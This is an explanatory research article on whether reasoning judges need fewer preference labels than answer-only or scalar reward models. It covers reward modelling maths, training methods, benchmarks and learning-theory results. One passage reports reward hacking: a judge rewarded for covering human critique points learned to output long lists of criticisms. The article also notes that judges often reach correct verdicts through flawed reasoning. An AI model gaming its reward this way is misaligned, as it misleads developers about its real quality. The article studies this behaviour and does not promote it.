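# Does chain-of-thought reasoning help models learn preferences from small datasets?

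## How do models learn to judge preferences, and what does learning from fewer examples mean?

In language model research, preference learning means training a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use such models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure used to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot writes answers, a preference model scores them, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Developers also use preference models to filter training data and to pick the best of several drafts.

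All of this depends on comparisons, and human comparisons are expensive. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a data contract of about $500,000 as small, and adds that buyers have to book labellers for mathematics or code weeks ahead. A method that reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the comparisons would therefore be valuable.

A language model acting as a judge can name the better answer at once, or it can first write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then give its verdict. Several papers report that judges which reason first seem to need far fewer labelled examples. It is hard to attribute this to the reasoning alone, because these judges often also differ from the judges they are compared with in their training data, the model they started from, or how much computation they use for each verdict.

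### One preference pair, three learners

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label that marks the preferred one. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The annotator picks Response A, which names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short, blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the colour to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

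The label records that an annotator preferred response A to response B, but not why, and usually not by how much. Some annotators rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary choice before training. The preferred response may also be incorrect. Lambert points out that both responses in a pair may be wrong and a model can still learn from the comparison.

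A scalar reward model turns each response into one number. Developers build it from a language model by adding a small layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the text and produces a score. The model scores the prompt with response A, then, separately, the prompt with response B. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two scores into a probability. Writing $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores,

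$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. With $r_c$ for the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ for that of the rejected one,

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

Suppose the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 0.69. If the annotator picked A, the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, about 0.37. If the annotator picked B, it is $-\ln 0.31$, about 1.17. Equal scores would give a loss of $-\ln 0.5$, about 0.69, whichever response the annotator picked. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would produce the same prediction. When the annotator picked A, the training step raises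 A's score and lowers B's by amounts proportional to 0.31, the probability the model gave to B. This probability is close to zero for pairs the model already orders correctly and with confidence, so the model learns very little from them.

The formula is convenient but makes strong assumptions. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists ways real preferences violate them: preferences change during labelling, depend on framing and have several dimensions that the model reduces to one. Preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of single scores can reproduce.

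An answer-only judge uses the language model's ordinary text output. It takes the prompt and both responses together and produces "A" or "B" (or, in some designs, a rating) with no reasoning first. A developer can make one by prompting alone. *JudgeBench* (2024), a paper on testing judges, includes a "vanilla" judge that states its preferred response without an explanation. Training such a judge raises the probability of the correct letter. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.69 on the blue-sky pair, its loss is again 0.37, because it is solving the same two-way classification problem as the scalar model. A scalar model scores each response separately, whereas the judge can compare them directly. The judge can also learn to favor whichever response comes first, a fault the scalar model cannot have.

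A reasoning judge receives the same input as the answer-only judge and writes a reasoning trace before its verdict. On the blue-sky pair the trace might observe that the prompt wants one sentence, that both responses comply, and that only A supplies a mechanism; the verdict "A" would follow. Since the model produces the verdict after the trace and conditions on it, the probability of the verdict is an average over every trace the model might have written:

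$$P(\text{“A”}) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,P(\text{“A”} \mid t).$$

Nobody can compute that sum because there are too many possible traces. In practice, a user samples one trace and uses its verdict, or samples several and takes a vote. The same judge can therefore give different verdicts on the same pair in two runs. It may also generate hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while an answer-only judge generates one.

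Published terms do not exactly match these three learners. *RightDiff* (2026) reserves "generative reward model" for models that write a judgment before their preference, while the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the name for any model whose reward has to be extracted from generated text, which would include answer-only judges. The survey also describes hybrids that write a critique and then output a number. The loose naming matters because comparing a reasoning judge with a scalar reward model changes both the form of the output and the presence of reasoning, so a gap between them does not show what reasoning contributed. Comparing a reasoning judge with an answer-only judge changes only the reasoning, provided that everything else is equal.

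### Three ways to train a reasoning judge

A preference pair contains no trace, so a developer who wants a reasoning judge has to find the traces somewhere.

One source of reasoning traces is a stronger model. In distillation, this teacher writes a trace for each pair, and the student learns to imitate it word by word. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also gives the teacher the label and asks it to justify the annotator's choice, then trains the student on the trace followed by the correct verdict. The loss adds up over every token, so the student gets a target for each step of the argument as well as for the final letter. On the blue-sky pair, the answer-only judge is trained to output "A", while the distilled judge is also trained to reproduce the teacher's explanation that the missing mechanism was the deciding factor.

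The judge can also write its own traces. It samples several judgments for each pair, and the developer trains it on those whose verdict matches the label. The comparison models in *Judging the Justification* (2026) are trained on sampled judgments sorted only by whether the verdict was correct. The paper's own method also uses about 3,000 pairs that rank the rationales themselves. Such rankings are worth having because a correct verdict is only weak evidence of good reasoning. A judge that guesses between two options is right half the time, and if it writes eight traces for a pair, the chance that at least one reaches the correct verdict is above 99 per cent. Some of the traces kept for training will therefore argue badly for the right answer. Pairs that the judge gets wrong in every sample drop out, so the remaining set favours pairs it could already judge correctly.

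Reinforcement learning does not need stored traces. The judge writes a judgment, and a simple program compares the verdict with the label and assigns a reward. In RM-R1, the reward is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. If the judge is right with probability $p$, its average reward is $2p-1$, so maximising reward also maximises accuracy. Suppose the judge evaluates the blue-sky pair eight times and picks A, the labelled answer, six times, for an average reward of 0.5. An algorithm that compares judgments within such a group makes the six correct judgments and their traces more probable, and the two wrong ones less probable. If all eight verdicts agree, they earn the same reward, so the pair has no effect on the judge's accuracy. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the judge close to its starting point.

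According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the field moved from prompting to imitation and related methods, and more recently to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Developers also combine these methods, most often by distilling first and then applying reinforcement learning. The methods differ greatly when datasets are small, because distillation adds text from outside, while reinforcement learning and self-written traces rely on what the model already knew and the same labels an answer-only judge uses.

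### The tests

Researchers measure all these models by accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model picks the response labeled as better in the test. Five tests appear repeatedly in the literature.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) pairs a chosen and a rejected response to each prompt in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) puts subtle errors in the rejected responses and presents every response in three styles to test whether length and formatting affect a model's judgments. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 everyday scenarios with more than 18,000 pairs, and adds a harder format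 in which the model must rank one chosen response above every rejected response in a list. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and presents each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for position.

These benchmarks only partly measure preference in the ordinary sense. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes JudgeBench as a test of objective correctness rather than subjective preference, and much of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 also depends on facts, working code or right answers. A judge that writes out a calculation before deciding could score much higher on such items without learning anything about taste. RMB comes closer to measuring taste, but its labels derive from ratings by GPT-4. When Zhou and colleagues had people compare a sample of pairs, their choices agreed with GPT-4's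 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

Disagreement among people also limits how accurate any learner can be. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy between 60 and 70% for older test sets of human preferences, because the annotators disagreed with each other. A learner may therefore have learned everything in the labels even if its accuracy on such data stops improving at 68%.

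Small tests are also noisy. With 350 pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a 95% margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way from sampling alone. Several of the differences that papers report between judges are smaller than that.

Scalar reward models can outperform generative judges. In Malik and colleagues' results, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters came first with an average of 84.1, ahead of much larger general-purpose models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. Lambert also says that generative judges tend to score below existing reward models on such tests. Results from newer reasoning judges have called this lead into question, but the sample-efficiency claim is about how much accuracy each method gets from a given number of labels, not which method scores highest overall.

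### Learning curves and the shape of a gap

How many examples a learner needs is one of the oldest questions in machine learning theory. In the classical version, which Zhao (2026) gives in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the learner has enough examples when the predictor that best fits them performs nearly as well as the best predictor available to it. For preference judges, researchers can study this experimentally. They train copies of the same starting model on, say, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 preference pairs, test each one on the same held-out pairs, and plot a learning curve, which shows accuracy against the number of training pairs.

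One method is more sample-efficient than another if it needs fewer labelled examples to reach the same accuracy. The data-equivalence ratio measures how many times more examples the less efficient method needs. If a reasoning judge reaches 72% accuracy after training on 1,000 pairs, and an answer-only judge needs 16,000, the ratio at that accuracy is 16.

A model can train on the same preference pairs more than once, so the number of pairs doesn't determine the number of training steps. Lambert reports that the most common practice with reward models is a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting, but Malik and colleagues found that more than one pass can help. A single pass over 1,000 pairs is a very short training run, so a baseline limited to one pass might seem to need more data when it mostly needed more training steps.

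The claim about small datasets is about how the advantage changes with dataset size, which the data-equivalence ratio at one point does not show. The figures below are invented to illustrate the possibilities. In all of them, the answer-only judge gains six points each time the number of pairs quadruples.

| Labelled pairs | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge, constant gap | Reasoning judge, shrinking gap | Reasoning judge, growing gap |
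|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 66% | 72% | 61% |
| 4,000 | 66% | 72% | 75% | 69% |
| 16,000 | 72% | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| 64,000 | 78% | 84% | 79% | 85% |

If the gap is constant, reasoning helps by the same amount at every dataset size. The benefit might then come from something that has little to do with learning from the pairs, such as an ability to check sums that the judge had before any preference training. Starting the curve at zero pairs would show whether the benefit exists before that training.

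When the gap between the two judges shrinks as training data grows, reasoning lets a judge learn from fewer examples. The reasoning judge is 12 points ahead at 1,000 pairs but only one point ahead at 64,000, because the additional labels have let the answer-only judge nearly catch up.

If the two judges perform almost equally at 1,000 pairs and the reasoning judge's lead grows with more pairs, reasoning makes better use of more data. This would support using reasoning judges in a large laboratory with plenty of labels, but would give anybody with a small dataset little reason to use them.

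Only the shrinking gap clearly fits the claim that reasoning helps most when data are scarce. This is easy to miss from the data-equivalence ratio alone. In the constant-gap column, the reasoning judge at 1,000 pairs matches the answer-only judge at 4,000, and at 4,000 it matches the answer-only judge at 16,000, so the ratio is 4 both times. A paper could truthfully report that reasoning cuts the need for labels by three quarters, even though reasoning was no more useful with few pairs than with many. In the shrinking-gap column, the ratio falls from 16 at 1,000 pairs to about 8 at 4,000 and about 3 at 16,000.

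The gap between the judges will also shrink, whatever caused the early lead, if both are approaching a ceiling because the test is nearly solved or the annotators disagree. Many papers compare judges at only one dataset size, which cannot distinguish the three patterns.

Most published scores don't belong on a single learning curve, because the models differ in more than the number of training examples. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) warns that its figures for outside models are not directly comparable with its own baselines, since those models differ in data curation and in the underlying pretrained model. Some researchers try to make comparisons fairer by matching the amount of data. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), for example, trains on a random sample of 20,000 examples to match the data scale of other methods, but the examples themselves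 may still differ in content or quality.

If the reasoning judge does better, the cause may be something other than the reasoning. One judge may have trained on more preference pairs or cleaner ones. The reasoning traces may contain information from a teacher model that the labels lack. The reasoning judge may have started from a better model that could already judge well before it saw any preference pairs. It may also do better because it uses extra computation to write hundreds of tokens before each verdict. Finally, the researchers may have chosen which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to report in a way that favoured one judge.

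## Why might written reasoning reduce the number of examples needed?

At least four mechanisms could let a reasoning judge learn from fewer preference pairs than an answer-only judge. Writing out its reasoning may help the model use knowledge it already has. It may learn more from the reasoning traces it trains on than from the labels. The extra steps may let it solve problems it cannot solve in one step. Reinforcement learning may also make more use of each label. These mechanisms depend on different conditions and predict different learning curves, so an experiment could in principle rule some out.

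### Choosing among criteria the model already knows

A language model's pretraining data includes many reviews, marking schemes and arguments about what makes an answer good. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Think-RM* that judges that write explanations draw on what they learned from this text, and therefore cope better with scarce data than scalar reward models do. On this account, the judge can already describe criteria such as accuracy and brevity, so the labels only have to show which ones matter to the annotators.

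A standard result in learning theory gives an idea of how much this could save. Suppose the judge chooses from a finite set $H$ of possible rules, one of which reproduces every label, and it picks any rule that agrees with all the training pairs. A bad rule, with an error rate above $\varepsilon$, agrees with one random label with probability below $1-\varepsilon$. It agrees with $n$ labels with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Since there are at most $|H|$ bad rules, the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

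$$n = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the goal is a 95% chance of ending up with a rule that is at least 90% accurate. A judge needs about 724 examples to reach it when choosing among $2^{100}$ rules, but about 100 when choosing among $2^{10}$. Ten criteria that the annotators either care about or ignore would give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations.

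This idealised case assumes the labels have no noise. When no rule fits every label, the number of examples in the usual guarantee scales with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. Getting within ten points of the best available rule then takes more examples, about 14,600 for the large set and about 2,100 for the small one. The reduction is still about sevenfold.

The calculation also assumes that the short list contains a good rule. If the annotators care about something not among the ten criteria, the judge may never reach 90% accuracy, and a judge with the larger set will eventually overtake it.

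A more basic problem is that an answer-only judge starts from the same pretrained model, so it has the same knowledge. The mechanism works only if writing a criterion down makes it easier to apply than leaving it implicit in the model's internal state. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

If this is the main mechanism, the reasoning judge's lead should be large with few pairs and shrink as labels are added. The lead should also depend on the rule behind the labels. To test this, a researcher could relabel the pairs so that the better response is always the one whose first letter comes earlier in the alphabet. Prior knowledge of good answers would not help with that rule, so if the reasoning judge kept its lead, that would be evidence against this explanation.

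### A trace carries more than one bit

A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. On the blue-sky pair, the label "A" could reflect a preference for scientific vocabulary, for a formal tone or for naming a mechanism. A reasoning trace that identifies the missing mechanism as the deciding factor rules out most of the other explanations.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turn this idea into a theorem. In their set-up, a hidden rule produces both a trace and an answer for each input. The learner sees both during training, but its test score depends only on the answer. They define the CoT information at error level $\varepsilon$ by looking for the bad rule that is hardest to tell apart from the true one:

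$$I(\varepsilon) = \inf_{h:\ \mathrm{error}(h)>\varepsilon} -\ln P(h \text{ gives the same trace and the same answer as the true rule}).$$

For a finite set of rules, the number of examples needed has the same form as before, with $I(\varepsilon)$ in place of $\varepsilon$:

$$n = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}.$$

Suppose every rule that gets more than 10% of the verdicts wrong also differs from the correct rule in its trace or verdict on at least 60% of the pairs. Then $I(0.1)$ is at least $-\ln 0.4$, about 0.92, and the judge choosing among $2^{100}$ rules needs about 79 examples instead of 724. It needs fewer examples because two rules can agree on most verdicts while reaching them through different reasoning.

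How much a trace helps depends on what is in it. If the trace is unrelated to the verdict, $I(\varepsilon)$ is no larger than with answers alone, so the trace doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. If one trace reveals the whole rule, one example is enough. Altabaa and colleagues also simulated two cases between these extremes. In the first, the hidden rule was a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads a string and then accepts or rejects it. The trace listed the states the machine visited. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted a data-equivalence ratio of about 600, and the measured ratio was between 100 and 1,000. In the second, the rule repeatedly applied a weighted threshold to the last eight bits of a sequence. The theory predicted a ratio of about 6, and the measured ratio was about 5.

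The automaton's traces are so valuable because each one shows many entries in the machine's table of moves. A paragraph about why one answer is clearer than another may reveal far less about an annotator's taste.

Other theorems address whether long traces are harder to learn from. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, study a rule that generates one token at a time for $T$ steps, with the last token as the answer. For a finite set of rules, their guarantee is the same whether or not the learner sees the intermediate tokens. For infinite sets, the guarantees differ. The paper measures the size of these sets by the VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Leaving aside the accuracy terms, a learner that sees only answers may need about $Td$ examples,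 while one that sees traces needs about $d\log T$. They also prove that the $Td$ figure is sometimes unavoidable. For any $d$ and $T$, there is a set of rules for which any learning method given fewer than $Td/2$ answers can, with a probability of at least 80%, have an error of at least 25%.

That is a worst case. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, show that when the learner sees only answers, the number of examples needed can grow with $T$ at almost any rate, from not at all to linearly, depending on the set of rules. So traces greatly reduce the number of examples needed on some tasks and barely reduce it on others. The paper also shows that with traces, this number does not depend on $T$, although the bound has a constant that can be very large.

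Later work removes most of that constant. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats each complete trace as a single label and compares the difficulty of learning it with that of learning one step. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, give a simple method that achieves the best possible rate for binary tokens. It trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote at every token. For a trace of 1,000 tokens and $\delta = 0.05$, their formula gives 16 predictors. The number of examples needed is of the same order as for learning to predict a single token, regardless of the trace's length.

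### Human preferences break the theorems' assumptions

These guarantees mostly assume that some rule available to the learner reproduces every trace and answer exactly. Human preference data cannot satisfy this assumption, because annotators disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. Hanneke and colleagues also assume that each input has one correct output. They regard this as natural for yes-or-no questions but note that it fails for tasks such as theorem proving, where many proofs are valid. Preference pairs resemble yes-or-no questions, but two careful annotators can answer the same one differently, and either could justify the choice in several ways.

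The theorems also assume a trace that records how the true rule reached its answer. In preference training, the trace is usually an explanation that a teacher model wrote afterwards, sometimes with access to the label, as in RM-R1. The annotator may have chosen for a different reason, or for no clear reason.

In *CoT Information*, Altabaa and colleagues also analyse the case where no available rule perfectly predicts both the traces and the verdicts. Traces can do harm in this case, whereas they can never increase the number of examples needed when a perfect rule exists. Suppose one rule predicts every verdict correctly, but no rule can reproduce any of the traces. A learner that tries to match trace and verdict together then has no basis for choosing between the rules, because they all do equally badly on the traces. A learner that ignored the traces would have found the right rule. Traces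 help in this setting only if rules that reproduce them better also predict the verdicts better.

The theorems therefore show that traces can reduce the number of examples needed, and under what conditions, but they don't imply that traces will do so for human preferences. The explanation can be tested in trained judges by swapping each trace for one of similar length that reaches the same verdict about a different pair. If the judge learns from the content of the traces, the swap should remove the benefit. If the benefit survives, it comes from something else, such as the computation the judge does while writing.

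### Steps the model cannot take in one pass

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. An answer-only judge has to compute its verdict within one pass. A reasoning judge can write down an intermediate result and build on it, because each token it writes is fed back in as input.

*CoT Information* gives the example of asking whether 8.9 or 8.10 is larger. Earlier systems such as GPT-4 might get this wrong when answering directly, but a trace can rewrite 8.9 as 8.90 and compare the digits one at a time. The same would apply to a preference pair in which one response has an error in the seventh line of a calculation, because the judge has to redo the calculation to notice it.

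Theorems also support this. Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof by Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic that a transformer that writes intermediate tokens can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer. They also cite Merrill and Sabharwal, who relate what a transformer can compute to the number of steps it writes. But Altabaa and colleagues point out that such results show only that a suitable network exists, not whether training would find it or how many examples that would take.

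Joshi and colleagues address learning more directly. They show that finding a rule that fits only the final answers of a long process can be computationally intractable, even when it is easy to find a single-step rule that fits the data. The search becomes tractable when the traces are available. However, this saves computing time, which is a separate problem from having too few labels.

Extra computation gives only indirect support to the claim about small datasets. If the answer-only judge cannot compute the right function, its accuracy should level off however many labels it gets, while the reasoning judge keeps improving, so the gap between them would stay constant or grow as labels are added. Reasoning could still reduce the number of labels needed if the answer-only judge makes up for the missing steps by learning many special cases, but then the advantage should appear only on pairs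 that need several steps.

This mechanism would be less plausible if the advantage were equally large on pairs that differ only in tone. It would also be less plausible if a judge trained on traces kept its full lead when it had to answer immediately at test time, without the extra steps. If the traces helped mainly as training data, the judge should keep much of its lead even without those steps.

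### Many traces for one label

Reinforcement learning lets the judge attempt the same pair many times. Hong and colleagues use it after training their judge to imitate long traces from a reasoning model. They consider reinforcement learning essential because the judge can try varied traces and learn which kinds of reasoning work. In one version, the judge also rates how strong the preference is, and it gets half the reward if it picks the right response but the wrong strength.

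Sampling several traces per pair produces more rewards, but it adds no information about the annotators' preferences beyond what the labels contain. With eight traces per pair, 1,000 pairs produce 8,000 rewards, but every reward comes from one of the same 1,000 labels, which together contain at most 1,000 bits about those preferences. Sampling can still help the judge find, among its own ways of reasoning, one that fits the labels.

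An answer-only judge has much less to gain from repeated attempts, because it has only two possible outputs and the ordinary training loss already accounts for the probability of both. A reasoning judge can reach "A" through many different traces, so training can use repeated attempts to search for good ones. This works only if the model already produces some good traces, so it depends on the same prior knowledge as the idea of choosing among known criteria.

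To test whether reinforcement learning gets more out of each label, a researcher could fix the set of pairs and vary the number of traces per pair, say from 2 to 8 to 32. If it does, the judge's accuracy should rise with the number of traces, and by more than it does when the same computation is used for extra passes with fewer traces. If accuracy stayed flat, that would suggest reinforcement learning isn't getting more out of each label.

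### Two-way labels reward lucky guesses

As with self-written traces, some of the verdicts that reinforcement learning rewards will be lucky guesses. Suppose 40% of a judge's traces are sound and always lead to the labelled response, while the other 60% amount to guessing. Half the guesses will be right, so the judge earns a reward for 70% of its traces, and 30 of those 70 are unsound. That is 43% of everything it learns to repeat. In general, if a share $s$ of the traces is sound, the unsound share among the rewarded ones is

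$$\frac{(1-s)/2}{s+(1-s)/2} = \frac{1-s}{1+s}.$$

With four options and the same 40%, the unsound share would fall to 27%. With an open-ended mathematics problem, it would be close to zero because the right number is hard to reach by accident.

Over enough pairs, training should still favour sound traces even though lucky guesses are also rewarded. In the example, the average reward is 0.7. A sound trace always scores 0.3 above that average, while a guess scores 0.3 above it half the time and 0.7 below it the other half, for a mean of 0.2 below.

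A small dataset lacks enough pairs to expose bad reasoning, and extra samples from the same pair may not help because bad reasoning is often consistent. For example, traces that argue for the longer response will reach the same verdict on a given pair every time. If the longer response is labelled as better, 32 such traces will all be rewarded. Only other pairs, in which the shorter response is labelled as better, can expose the mistake. A habit that agrees with the labels 65% of the time will take more pairs to expose than one that agrees half the time.

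*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures how often judge models reach the right verdict for poor reasons. The researchers used HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which annotators also wrote critiques of the responses, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human one. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. The paper's summary gives a range of 20 to 30%, but two of these three figures are higher. On a set of mathematics problems, the same mismatch was extremely rare.

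A critique counts as "flawed" here if it did not match the human's main points, even if it gave a different but valid reason, so the figures may be too high. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparison, the measure agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 92% of 49 examples, which is too few for a precise estimate.

However, the verdicts that followed flawed critiques look much like guesses. The paper gives HelpSteer3 accuracies of 82% for Gemini, 80% for Claude and 65% for the RM-R1 judge. If those accuracies apply to the same pairs, and if sound critiques nearly always led to the right verdict, then flawed critiques led to the right verdict 54% of the time for Gemini, 58% for Claude and 45% for RM-R1, compared with 50% for random guessing.

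The paper's remedy is to reward the critique as well as the verdict. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, with a bonus if the critique's main arguments match those of the human critique. Because few datasets include human critiques, the researchers also train a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for pairs without one, and keep updating it as the judge changes. Without MetaRM, giving the bonus only on pairs that had human critiques worked worse than rewarding verdicts alone. The bonus also created new ways to exploit the reward. When the researchers scored critiques by how many of the human's points they covered, the judge learned to produce long lists of criticisms.

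The critique reward raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 71.3% to 73.8%, with the same training data and settings. The average gain across all seven tests was about 1.9 points. The paper reports a gain of 3.2 points, but it lists the full method's average as 64.8%, when its seven scores average 63.4%.

This supports the idea that a judge learns more from an explanation than from a label alone, at least when a human wrote the explanation. It is not evidence that reasoning reduces the number of labels needed, because both versions of the judge wrote out their reasoning and both trained on about 164,000 pairs. The better one also needed human critiques, which are expensive to collect.

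## Which results suggest that reasoning judges need less data, and were their training sets equal?

The most striking evidence that reasoning judges need less data comes from studies in which a reasoning model trained on a small dataset outperforms a non-reasoning model trained on a much larger one. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the larger dataset's labels were as good as the smaller one's, and on how much of the reasoning model's training data the reported count leaves out.

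### One per cent of the labels

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, report that their reasoning judge, ThinkPRM, needed far less training data than a judge that doesn't write out its reasoning. ThinkPRM is a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution and not just the final answer. It checks solutions to mathematics problems by discussing every step at length and marking each one correct or incorrect. The comparison model, DiscPRM, started from the same base model but learned to score each step without written reasoning.

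DiscPRM trained on all of PRM800K, a public dataset with about 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions. ThinkPRM trained on 1,000 solutions with about 8,100 step labels, roughly 1/88 as many labels as DiscPRM. To create ThinkPRM's training traces, QwQ-32B-Preview, an openly available reasoning model, wrote four critiques of each solution. The researchers kept a critique only if it agreed with the human label on every step, followed the required format and was no longer than 4,096 tokens.

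The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM had F1 scores of 87.3 and 85.7 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions to mathematics problems. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The paper reports that ThinkPRM led DiscPRM by up to 8 points.

Two further tests used problems outside mathematics, the only subject in either verifier's training data. Another model wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem, and the verifier's scores determined which answer to submit. ThinkPRM led DiscPRM by 8 percentage points on physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, and by 4.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The tests were small, so these leads amount to only about seven of the 86 physics questions and nine of the 200 programming problems. Part of the physics lead also comes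 from a sharp drop in DiscPRM's result at 32 solutions.

The base model could already verify solutions fairly well before training on these labels. With a simple prompt, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 72.8 and 67.8 on the same parts of ProcessBench. Asking it for the position of the first wrong step raised the scores to 77.7 and 76.6, still without training. With the simple prompt, between 13% and 19% of its outputs contained no usable verdict, often because it repeated itself or ran out of space. Training cut that share to 2.3%. Training also raised the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 5.0 to 76.3 on the first part and cut its unusable outputs from 51% to about 1%. A thousand examples may be plenty to teach a model to finish its reasoning and state a verdict in the right form. DiscPRM instead had to learn to compress its judgment of each step into a score.

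ThinkPRM is also a verifier, not a preference judge. A model can often check a step in a calculation by redoing it, but there is no such check for whether an annotator will like a joke. The result therefore supports only by analogy the claim that reasoning judges need less data to learn preferences.

### The nearest thing to equal labels

Khalifa and colleagues also plot learning curves for both 14-billion-parameter models on ProcessBench. They trained ThinkPRM on 500 and 1,000 solutions, and DiscPRM on 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 98,000. At 1,000 solutions, the two models have about the same number of labels. ThinkPRM trained on 1,000 solutions outperforms even DiscPRM trained on 98,000, so it is presumably well ahead of DiscPRM trained on 1,000.

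This is much closer to a matched comparison than the headline result, but the two training sets can differ even though they are the same size. The paper describes using the filter to prepare ThinkPRM's data, but not DiscPRM's. The filter kept only solutions on which QwQ's verdicts agreed with the human labels at every step, which would have removed many solutions with mistaken labels and many that were too hard for QwQ.

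Filtering also used labels that aren't included in the 8,100, because the researchers had to compare the rejected critiques with human labels too, but the omission is probably small. Applying the same procedure to the whole dataset produced 65,000 critiques. If they generated four critiques for each of the 98,000 solutions, or 392,000 in total, about one in six survived. At that rate, 1,000 surviving critiques would require about 6,000 attempts on 1,500 solutions, which have about 11,000 step labels. DiscPRM's full training set would still be 65 times larger.

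The amount of training may matter more. ThinkPRM was trained on its 1,000 examples three times in batches of 16, for about 190 updates, and each example contained about 1,000 tokens of reasoning to imitate. DiscPRM was trained on the full dataset once in batches of 8. If the researchers kept those settings for the version trained on 1,000 examples, it received only 125 updates, and some of its deficit could come from stopping too early. Training DiscPRM on the same 1,000 filtered solutions, for as many passes as improved it, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

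More data still helped ThinkPRM on competition mathematics. Versions trained on 65,000 critiques did better on the MATH-500 test than those trained on 1,000, but worse on subjects outside mathematics.

### Is one critique worth 40 preference pairs?

An earlier study, *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024), used the same pairs of actual preferences with and without written explanations. A language model wrote a short critique of each response, covering its helpfulness and correctness. One scalar reward model scored responses after reading the prompt, response and critique, while the baseline read only the prompt and response. Neither reward model wrote its own reasoning, so the study tests whether reading an explanation helps, not whether writing one does.

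The researchers trained both kinds of model on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs, starting from a 35-billion-parameter Cohere base model. The critiques came from Command R+, a larger Cohere model. On the RewardBench average, critiques helped most between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs, and the two models were about level at 200,000. The claim about small datasets predicts this shrinking gap. In the Reasoning and Chat Hard categories, critiques still helped somewhat at 200,000 pairs.

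The paper's best-known estimate is that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. To estimate this, the researchers trained models on 5,000 pairs with critiques from several critics, then looked up how many pairs the baseline needed to reach the same score.

| Critic that annotated 5,000 pairs | Pairs the baseline needed | Data-equivalence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Command R | about 62,000 | about 12 |
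| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | about 62,000 | about 12 |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 | about 18 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |

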